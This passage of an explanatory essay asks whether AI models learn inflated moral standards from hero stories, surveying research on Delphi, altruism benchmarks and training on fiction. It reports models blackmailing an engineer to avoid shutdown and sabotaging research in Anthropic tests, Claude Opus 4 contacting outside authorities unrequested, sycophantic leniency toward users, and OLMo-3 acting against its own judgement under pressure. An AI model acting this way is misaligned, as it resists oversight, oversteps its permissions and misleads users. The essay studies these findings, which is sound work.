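| Throwing the rope | Normative | Good | Good, pressure to do it |
| Throwing with the left hand | Normative | Neutral | Neutral, discretionary |
| Walking on | Non-normative | Bad | Bad, pressure not to |

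Only the last column distinguishes all four categories of action. Delphi's three classes could do so too if someone asked about both doing and not doing each act, which are the two questions that define the categories. For example, diving in and throwing the rope are both good, but not diving in is all right, while not throwing the rope is bad.

Delphi's wording can also preserve the distinction, because "it's expected" means something different from "it's good". *TrustGPT* (2023), a test of language models that reuses the Social Chemistry judgements, loses the distinction by merging "you should" and "it's expected" into "it's good", and "it's rude" into "it's bad". A model that treated every good deed as a duty could get a perfect score on such a test.

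A different solution is to penalize only what is bad. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* with GALAD, an agent that plays text adventure games. They trained a small model to suggest actions and used Delphi to estimate how likely each example action was to be bad. The more likely it was, the less the small model learned from it. Good and neutral actions counted equally, so GALAD got no extra credit for altruism. It did about 4% better at the games than the best earlier agents and showed about 25% less harmful behaviour than agents taught values by other methods.

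An agent like GALAD has a minimum standard of conduct but no ideal. It wouldn't learn that everyone has to dive into the river, or that diving is admirable. Its minimum depends on whether Delphi can classify doing nothing as bad. If Delphi classed "walk away from the river" as neutral, GALAD could walk away without penalty.

More detailed labels are also harder to agree on. Ammanabrolu and colleagues asked people to check the games' existing moral labels in 210 situations. People agreed with the labels on whether an action was good or bad 67% of the time. Agreement fell to 24% when they also had to match the labels on whom the action affected and how serious it was. People might find it just as hard to agree on whether an act was required, particularly in the cases that matter most.

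*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, argues that a model that gives moral verdicts can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms, although Delphi's developers said it only describes people's moral judgements. If the man with the rope asked such a system whether he should have dived and it said yes, he would feel more pressure, and so might the next person in his position.

### A worked example with invented numbers

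An invented example can show how badly a learner can go wrong and which mistakes it could correct. Suppose each person has a score for how much they give up for others. The scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, and duty requires a score of at least 20, so about 16% of people fall short. Storytellers write only about people who score above 50, the top 2.3%.

One learner assumes that protagonists do at least their duty, so it takes the lowest score among them, 50, as the minimum. It condemns the 97.7% of people who score below that. Most of them did their duty, because the true minimum is 20 and about 82% of the population scores between 20 and 50.

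Another learner takes the average protagonist as its standard. Protagonists score above 50 and average about 53.7, so this learner condemns 99.1% of people, including about six in ten of the heroes in its own stories.

A cleverer learner would realize that stories leave most people out. Suppose it knows that people's scores follow a bell curve and that stories cover only the top 2.3%. On any bell curve, that group starts 2 standard deviations above the mean and averages about 0.37 standard deviations above that point. In the stories, the lowest score is 50 and the average is 53.7. The gap of 3.7 points is about 0.37 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 10 points. The mean for everyone is therefore about 20 points below 50, or 30.

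The learner has now worked out how ordinary people behave without reading about any of them. This depends heavily on the bell curve, since it is guessing about 97.7% of people from the other 2.3%, and real behaviour may not be so tidy. But even a perfect correction wouldn't tell it where duty lies. The same stories and the same population are compatible with any of these answers:

| If duty requires | Share of people who fall short |
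|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 40 | 84% |

More stories of the same kind wouldn't help, because every row predicts exactly the same stories. If the learner assumed that average conduct is enough, it would condemn half the population, and its standard would fall if everybody became more selfish.

To choose between the rows, the learner needs to know who gets blamed. Suppose some stories also mention minor characters. A man who scores 12 gets an angry letter from his sister, and a woman who scores 18 loses a friend over it. Nobody reproaches the neighbour who scores 22 or the cousin who scores 35. The learner can now place the minimum between 18 and 22 using only these four people, none of them a hero. It should rely on blame from people like the sister rather than on a hero's own guilt, because heroes often demand more of themselves than of others.

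Stories select whom to blame as well as whom to admire. A newspaper is more likely to report on a man who left his own child in the river than on one who was a little slow to throw a rope. If everyone blamed in print scores below 5 for their conduct and everyone praised scores above 50, the learner knows only that the minimum acceptable score is somewhere in between. *Goofus & Gallant* has the same gap in the middle.

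The most useful cases are close to the line between acceptable and wrong conduct, and people discuss those mostly in ordinary arguments, advice columns and online forums where someone asks whether he was in the wrong. Delphi's training data included judgements from such forums. Al Nahian and colleagues blamed them for some of its biased verdicts, with some reason, since a learner that relies on other people's blame picks up their idea of the minimum required, including their mistakes. But if the man with the rope posted his question in such a forum, the replies would include judgements of whether he was in the wrong, which the story about the diver leaves out.

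## What current language models demand of themselves and of people

Developers train current language models on stories about people like the diver and on forum threads where people like the man with the rope ask whether they did wrong. The models' training data, unlike Quixote's reading, therefore contains plenty of blame as well as admiration. Later training as an assistant could correct an inflated moral standard or create one. Researchers know more about models' wrongdoing and kindness than about which acts models classify as beyond duty.

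### Stories about well-behaved AIs

The best evidence about how stories change a model's conduct comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2025 it published tests in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this partly to fiction. They think Claude's safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned from predicting text. In their view, it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted like an AI in science fiction, where many AIs behave badly. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

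If this explanation is right, stories did give the model a wrong standard, but one that was too low. The explanation also suggests revising premise (2), that the agent takes protagonists as its model of right conduct. Claude seems to have copied the character whose position was most like its own, whether or not that character was the protagonist. Human heroes may then influence a model's conduct less than fictional AIs do.

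Anthropic's remedy was more fiction. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write stories about an AI that behaves in line with Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. They trained a base model, one that has only learned to predict text, on these stories and then on a general set of chat transcripts. It misbehaved significantly less often than a model trained without the stories. In a larger experiment, they added about 12,000 stories, none specifically about blackmail, to a collection of other documents, many of them about the constitution. This cut blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on the other documents alone.

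Few of these characters seem to have been heroes. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations with users, and models tend by default to write pleasant protagonists who face little hardship. Kutasov and colleagues wanted the AI characters to have good mental health, so the stories showed them setting healthy boundaries, managing self-criticism and staying calm when a conversation became hard. A character who sets boundaries shows that one can be good and still say no, which is roughly the opposite of an inflated standard. However, the researchers aren't sure that portraying good mental health mattered, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

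The stories also narrated the characters' thoughts, so that a model could learn the reasons for an action along with the action. A related experiment suggests that reasons matter a good deal. The team collected about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant could have done something unethical to reach its goal and didn't. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on them reduced its misconduct only from 22% to 15%, although the training scenarios closely resembled the tests. The team then produced new transcripts using extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its values, and deleted the instructions before training. With the best set of instructions, misconduct fell to about 3%.

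This is encouraging for a learner that hears about the diver. Someone who only sees her dive learns what she did. If she adds that she used to be a lifeguard, could see a way out of the current, and would never have asked a weaker swimmer to follow her, he also learns when diving in makes sense and for whom. But heroes often give misleading reasons. A learner that took "I had no choice" as an explanation might learn an inflated standard more thoroughly than one that only watched.

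Kutasov and colleagues got their most efficient result from transcripts in which the assistant advised a user who faced the dilemma. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice improved Claude's own conduct as much as about 85 million tokens in which the assistant itself faced the dilemma. Human heroes commonly hold themselves to a stricter standard than they hold others to, but practice at advising other people changed how the model itself acted. A model's standards for itself and for others may be more closely connected than a hero's. If so, training a model to tell users that they must be heroes might also make the model itself reckless, though the team didn't test this.

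The experiments measured blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Nearly everyone has a duty not to do these things, even when that requires a considerable sacrifice, so these acts are more like stealing from the pharmacy than staying out of the river. A model that never blackmails anyone may have the right minimum standard or a greatly inflated one, because both rule out blackmail.

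### Altruism in models and in people

Studies that compare models with people come closer to measuring an excess of goodness. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the responses of a representative sample of 285 Americans with those of several models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models either advised someone or answered as a research participant would. In the dilemmas that set a person's own interest against the good of a group, the models' answers were more altruistic than the participants'.

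This is weaker evidence of an inflated standard than it sounds. People often fail to do their share in such situations, so a model that does its share is more altruistic than they are without going beyond duty. The meaning of altruistic answers also depends on how the model was asked. If it was playing a participant, it overestimated how well people behave. If it was giving advice, it set a higher standard than most people meet, which one might want from an adviser.

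The other dilemmas set the greater good against a moral rule. In these, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the participants, favouring inaction over action more often. Cheung and colleagues found the same bias in a second study with 490 people. They also found that all the models except GPT-4o were biased towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so rephrasing the question could change the advice even when the physical action stayed the same. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases also appeared in more realistic situations, where people showed neither.

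Suppose the man who threw the rope asks a model with these biases about his conduct. If he asks "Was it wrong to stay on the bank?", a bias towards "no" makes the model more likely to reassure him. If he asks "Was it all right to stay on the bank?", the same bias makes it more likely to tell him he did wrong. The omission bias would mostly help him, but it might also help the walker, who did nothing. However, the dilemmas in the study involved breaking a moral rule to do good, and neither diving in nor throwing a rope breaks one, so the biases may be smaller in this case.

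A model gives up nothing by recommending generosity, so researchers have also put models into games where an agent's own score or survival is at stake. The results differ a good deal between models. In the simulations for *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models quickly reached the outcome that was best for the whole group. More than half the actions of Gemini and one of the DeepSeek models were altruistic even when they could not post messages to one another. Other models behaved much more selfishly. In the repeated games of *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), agents often failed to act morally when it meant a lower payoff, even though the instructions framed the game in explicitly moral terms.

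One recent experiment comes fairly close to Urmson's soldier. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents that depended on a failing shared resource voted on a law that could remove one of them, and the agent facing removal had one of the five votes. When the instructions described sacrifice as a communal duty, agents became more willing to remove themselves but no more willing to exile others. When the instructions appealed to self-interest, agents became more willing to remove others and less willing to remove themselves.

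The agents whose prompts mentioned communal duty thus behaved like the heroes who demand sacrifice only of themselves. But a few words in a prompt produced this behavior, and the researchers conclude that the agents are "governed by how they are asked". If that holds more widely, a model may not have one fixed standard of sacrifice that stories could raise.

Models do not always do what they judge right. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested OLMo-3, an openly available model, in scenarios that the researchers had selected because of how the model acted in them. Under pressure, OLMo-3 took an action it had judged wrong in about 19% of cases. It did so in 10% of cases without the pressure, so part of the 19% is noise, and in 58% when an operator explicitly ordered the action. A model could likewise tell researchers that nobody has to be a hero and then act as though it had to be one, or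 the reverse.

### Bold intervention without a request

Anthropic's May 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 describes behavior that looks like excess heroism. In one set of tests, the model had access to tools and instructions that encouraged it to take initiative, and it found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. In some of these tests it took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as contacting outside authorities.

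Reporting an employer to the police can be heroic for a human employee, because she may lose her job and her friends. A language model has neither to lose, so it lacks the usual excuse for holding back. The better argument for restraint is that the model may be wrong. It may have seen only some of the documents, or somebody may have planted them, and its report could then harm an innocent person.

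Anthropic takes roughly this view in the constitution it published in 2026. Claude may object and may refuse to take part, but for now it should not report people to outsiders on its own initiative. Anthropic concedes that an exemplary human professional might sometimes do more, but says that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and that society has no arrangements for AI whistle-blowers. The instructions that worked best in the experiment with transcripts were similar, in that an assistant that meets an unjust rule should say plainly that it is unjust, argue for changing it, and then leave the decision to humans.

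Here Anthropic is telling a model not to imitate an exemplar, much as Jacques de Vitry told his readers not to imitate Mary of Oignies. Such a rule would stop a model from treating some heroic acts as its duty, whatever it had learned from stories. The rule doesn't settle what the model should expect of a human employee who finds the same documents and asks whether she has to go to the police.

### Severity towards strangers and leniency towards users

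Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and compared the ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. The models ranked the kinds of violation in roughly the same order as people did. On average, though, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely, including care violations such as a teenage boy chuckling at an amputee on the subway. They judged violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely, and the gap was widest for loyalty, as when an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year.

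A model that is unusually strict about care would presumably be strict with the walker, and most people would agree with it. Kirgis's results don't show that it would be strict with the man who threw the rope, because nearly all the descriptions were of people doing something wrong rather than people doing less than they might have. The exceptions were acts that only break a social convention, such as using an old rotary phone and refusing to buy a new one. Models other than Grok and Meta's gave these an average score of about zero, so most models did not treat harmless oddity as wrongdoing. Keeping an old phone is not much like failing to help someone, though, so this is only mildly reassuring.

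Models also seem to weigh relationships differently from people. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule could do good. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The hero of an action film would kill him, but 19 of the 22 models mostly kept to the rules, and most companies' newer models did so more firmly. This is decent evidence that models don't simply copy protagonists.

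Sauter and Schirmer then changed the details. In a survey of 132 people, replacing the strangers with close relations shifted people's choices the most, by about 12 percentage points towards breaking the rule. For most models, spelling out the good consequences had the largest effect. A model that gives too little weight to family could misjudge the father who went back into a burning house for his baby by treating his act as just as optional as a stranger's.

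Models respond more gently to users who describe their own conduct. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied social sycophancy, the tendency of models to protect users' good opinions of themselves, and found models too lenient towards users. Their benchmark includes 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, along with the top-rated human reply to each post and the responses of eleven models.

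These results are compatible. Kirgis's models judged strangers described by someone else, while Cheng's models responded to people describing their own conduct. A model might well condemn the walker when a bystander describes him and comfort him when he writes in. Comfort is the right response to the man with the rope, but if the model would have comforted the walker too, its response is no evidence that it can identify where duty stops.

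A model that is lenient towards the user can also be harsh on somebody else. Suppose the drowned man's sister asks whether the man on the bank should have jumped in. A model that tends to support the user might agree that he should have, so it could apply an inflated standard when answering her and never when answering him. Testing only one of these conversations would give a misleading picture of the model's standard.

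### The words models use for obligation

Another way to look for an inflated standard is to count how often models tell people they must do things. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) counted positive modals of obligation, such as "must", "should" and "have to", per 10,000 words of text by models and by people. The text included news-style narratives, answers to questions, short fiction, student essays and the responses to Cheng's benchmark. In every comparison, the models used these words less often than present-day human writers did.

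The gap was largest for "should", "have to" and "had to", which people tend to use when telling someone directly what they are obliged to do. Models used "need to" at least as often as people when they gave instructions or answered questions. It is unclear whether models underuse "must", because the preprint's abstract lists it among the words they underuse, while its introduction lists it among those they use at least as often as people. Models' overall rates of obligation words were close to those in books published over the last century, and Hart and colleagues suggest that models learned to express obligation from formal, edited prose.

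This may not mean that models demand less of people than people do of each other, because the researchers counted words without judging what each sentence required of anyone. They acknowledge that one word can serve different purposes. "A braver man would have gone in after him" doesn't contain "should", but the man with the rope would probably find it worse than "You should have gone in after him". People also use "should" both to recommend and to require, so a model could use the word less often and still misjudge which acts are required and which are only recommended.

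The comparison with the advice forum may also make the human writers look milder than they are. Hart and colleagues excluded replies of fewer than 50 words, which removed almost none of the models' replies but 46% of the human ones, and some of those short human replies may have been the bluntest.

The wording of advice still matters to the person reading it. Hart and colleagues cite an experiment by Kuang and Bicchieri in which telling people what they should do changed their idea of the norm, and their compliance with it, more than telling them what others do. A model that seldom tells users what they have to do may therefore affect their standards less than a blunt friend would. This is good for the man with the rope, but less good for someone who needs to hear that he had to pick it up.

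### Whether models separate duty from heroism

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether language models can distinguish required good acts from those that go beyond duty. Some common formats couldn't test this. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), for example, models rate acts from −10 for "very morally wrong" to 10 for "very morally virtuous". The dive would presumably score higher than throwing the rope, but the scores couldn't show that only one of them was a duty, for the same reason that a single reward can't.

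The closest thing to a direct test uses the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire Kahane and colleagues published in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018). People rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7. Five of the statements concern impartial beneficence, or doing as much good as possible for everyone, and some of these describe a heroic act as a duty. According to one, a person who can save someone's life in an emergency only by losing a leg "is morally required to make this sacrifice". According to others, we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it, and it is wrong to keep money we don't really need if it could do a lot of good elsewhere.

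Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, put the statements to 15 models, ten times each with six differently worded instructions. One model's answers on beneficence were too inconsistent to use. Eleven of the other 14 averaged higher than the human sample, though for one the difference was not significant.

| Who answered | Average agreement with the five statements |
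|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 |
| ChatGPT (June 2023 version) | 4.78 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 |
| People | 3.65 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 3.64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 |

Several small models agreed quite strongly with statements that most people wouldn't accept. On the ordinary view of duty, that is an inflated standard. They were not just agreeing with everything, since Gemma averaged 2.42 on the scale's other four statements, which approve of harming innocent people for the greater good. The larger models were closer to the human average or below it. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

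The human average comes from 282 people, most of whom had been to college, but a survey of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries gave a similar figure of 3.88. The benchmark has bigger problems as a test of duty. Its published averages combine statements about sacrifice with more general ones, such as that we should care equally about everyone on the planet, so they don't show how any model responded to the statement about giving up a leg. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because the statements cover whether the sacrifice is required but not whether it is good. A model that denies that anyone has to give up a leg could still call the sacrifice admirable or foolish.

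An older study of Delphi came closer to asking about both. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir, 2022) turned each statement on the scale into two acts, such as sacrificing one's leg to save a life and choosing not to. Asking about each act is almost the same as asking the two questions that define a supererogatory act, whether doing it is good and whether not doing it is permissible. But the study measured how utilitarian Delphi was, so it treated the sacrifice as correct and the refusal as incorrect. A system that praised the sacrifice and excused the refusal would presumably have counted as an inconsistent utilitarian, although most people judge the two acts that way.

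Larger recent benchmarks don't separate duty from kindness either. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for judging how well models reason about 1,000 dilemmas. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal as a kindness, and the user asks whether he should force himself to eat it. A good answer might be that it would be nice of him but he doesn't have to. Some criteria may well reward saying so, but the benchmark groups its criteria under five headings, such as clear reasoning and harmless advice, and none concerns the difference between duty and kindness. The researchers also report that models lean towards certain ethical theories, among them act utilitarianism, under which no act goes beyond duty.

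Zhu and Lazar (2026) reply in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the benchmark underestimates models' moral knowledge. When they had three leading models write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had done, the models' lists covered 84% to 89% of what was in the philosophers' lists. The models' ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored only 68% to 72%. A model can therefore identify a consideration as relevant when asked for criteria and still leave it out of its answer. It might sort the four acts at the river correctly if a researcher asked it to, but fail to tell the man with the rope that he had done his duty.

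### Separating the effect of heroic stories from later training

Even if a current model had an inflated standard, these studies couldn't show that heroic stories had caused it. Nearly all of them tested finished assistants, which are shaped both by the text they learned from and by their developers' later training. An unusually demanding model might have learned its standard from stories like the diver's or from human raters who preferred high-minded answers, while a lenient one might have learned a sensible idea of duty from the forums or been trained to be agreeable. Marraffini and colleagues tested only models with this later training, and say that base models might have given different results.

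Kirgis says he can't tell which stage of training produced the differences he found. Models from the same company tended to give similar answers, which is consistent with an effect of later training, since companies probably differ more in how they train assistants than in the books they use. He also suggests that models may judge disloyalty leniently because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train directly. If he is right, stories would have little to do with this leniency.

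Anthropic's experiments provide stronger evidence because the models with and without the added stories received the same later training, so the difference between them is evidence of the stories' effect. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution survived a further round of training by reward, so later training need not erase what a model learns from documents. But the added stories were about AIs, seldom about heroes, and the tests measured wrongdoing. Both groups of models had also already learned from ordinary fiction, including stories about heroes, so the comparison can't show how human hero stories affected them.

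The same method could answer the question about heroes. Researchers could train one copy of a base model on thousands of rescue stories that mention only the diver, a second on the same stories with the man who threw the rope and what his neighbours said to him afterwards left in, and a third on unrelated stories. All three would then go through identical assistant training. Before and after that training, the researchers would ask each copy whether the man with the rope did wrong and whether the dive was good, putting the questions both as the man and as the sister. If the copy trained only on stories about the diver blamed the man at first and stopped after the assistant training, then stories can inflate a standard and later training can correct it. If it never blamed him, it had probably already learned from its other training data that nobody has to dive.
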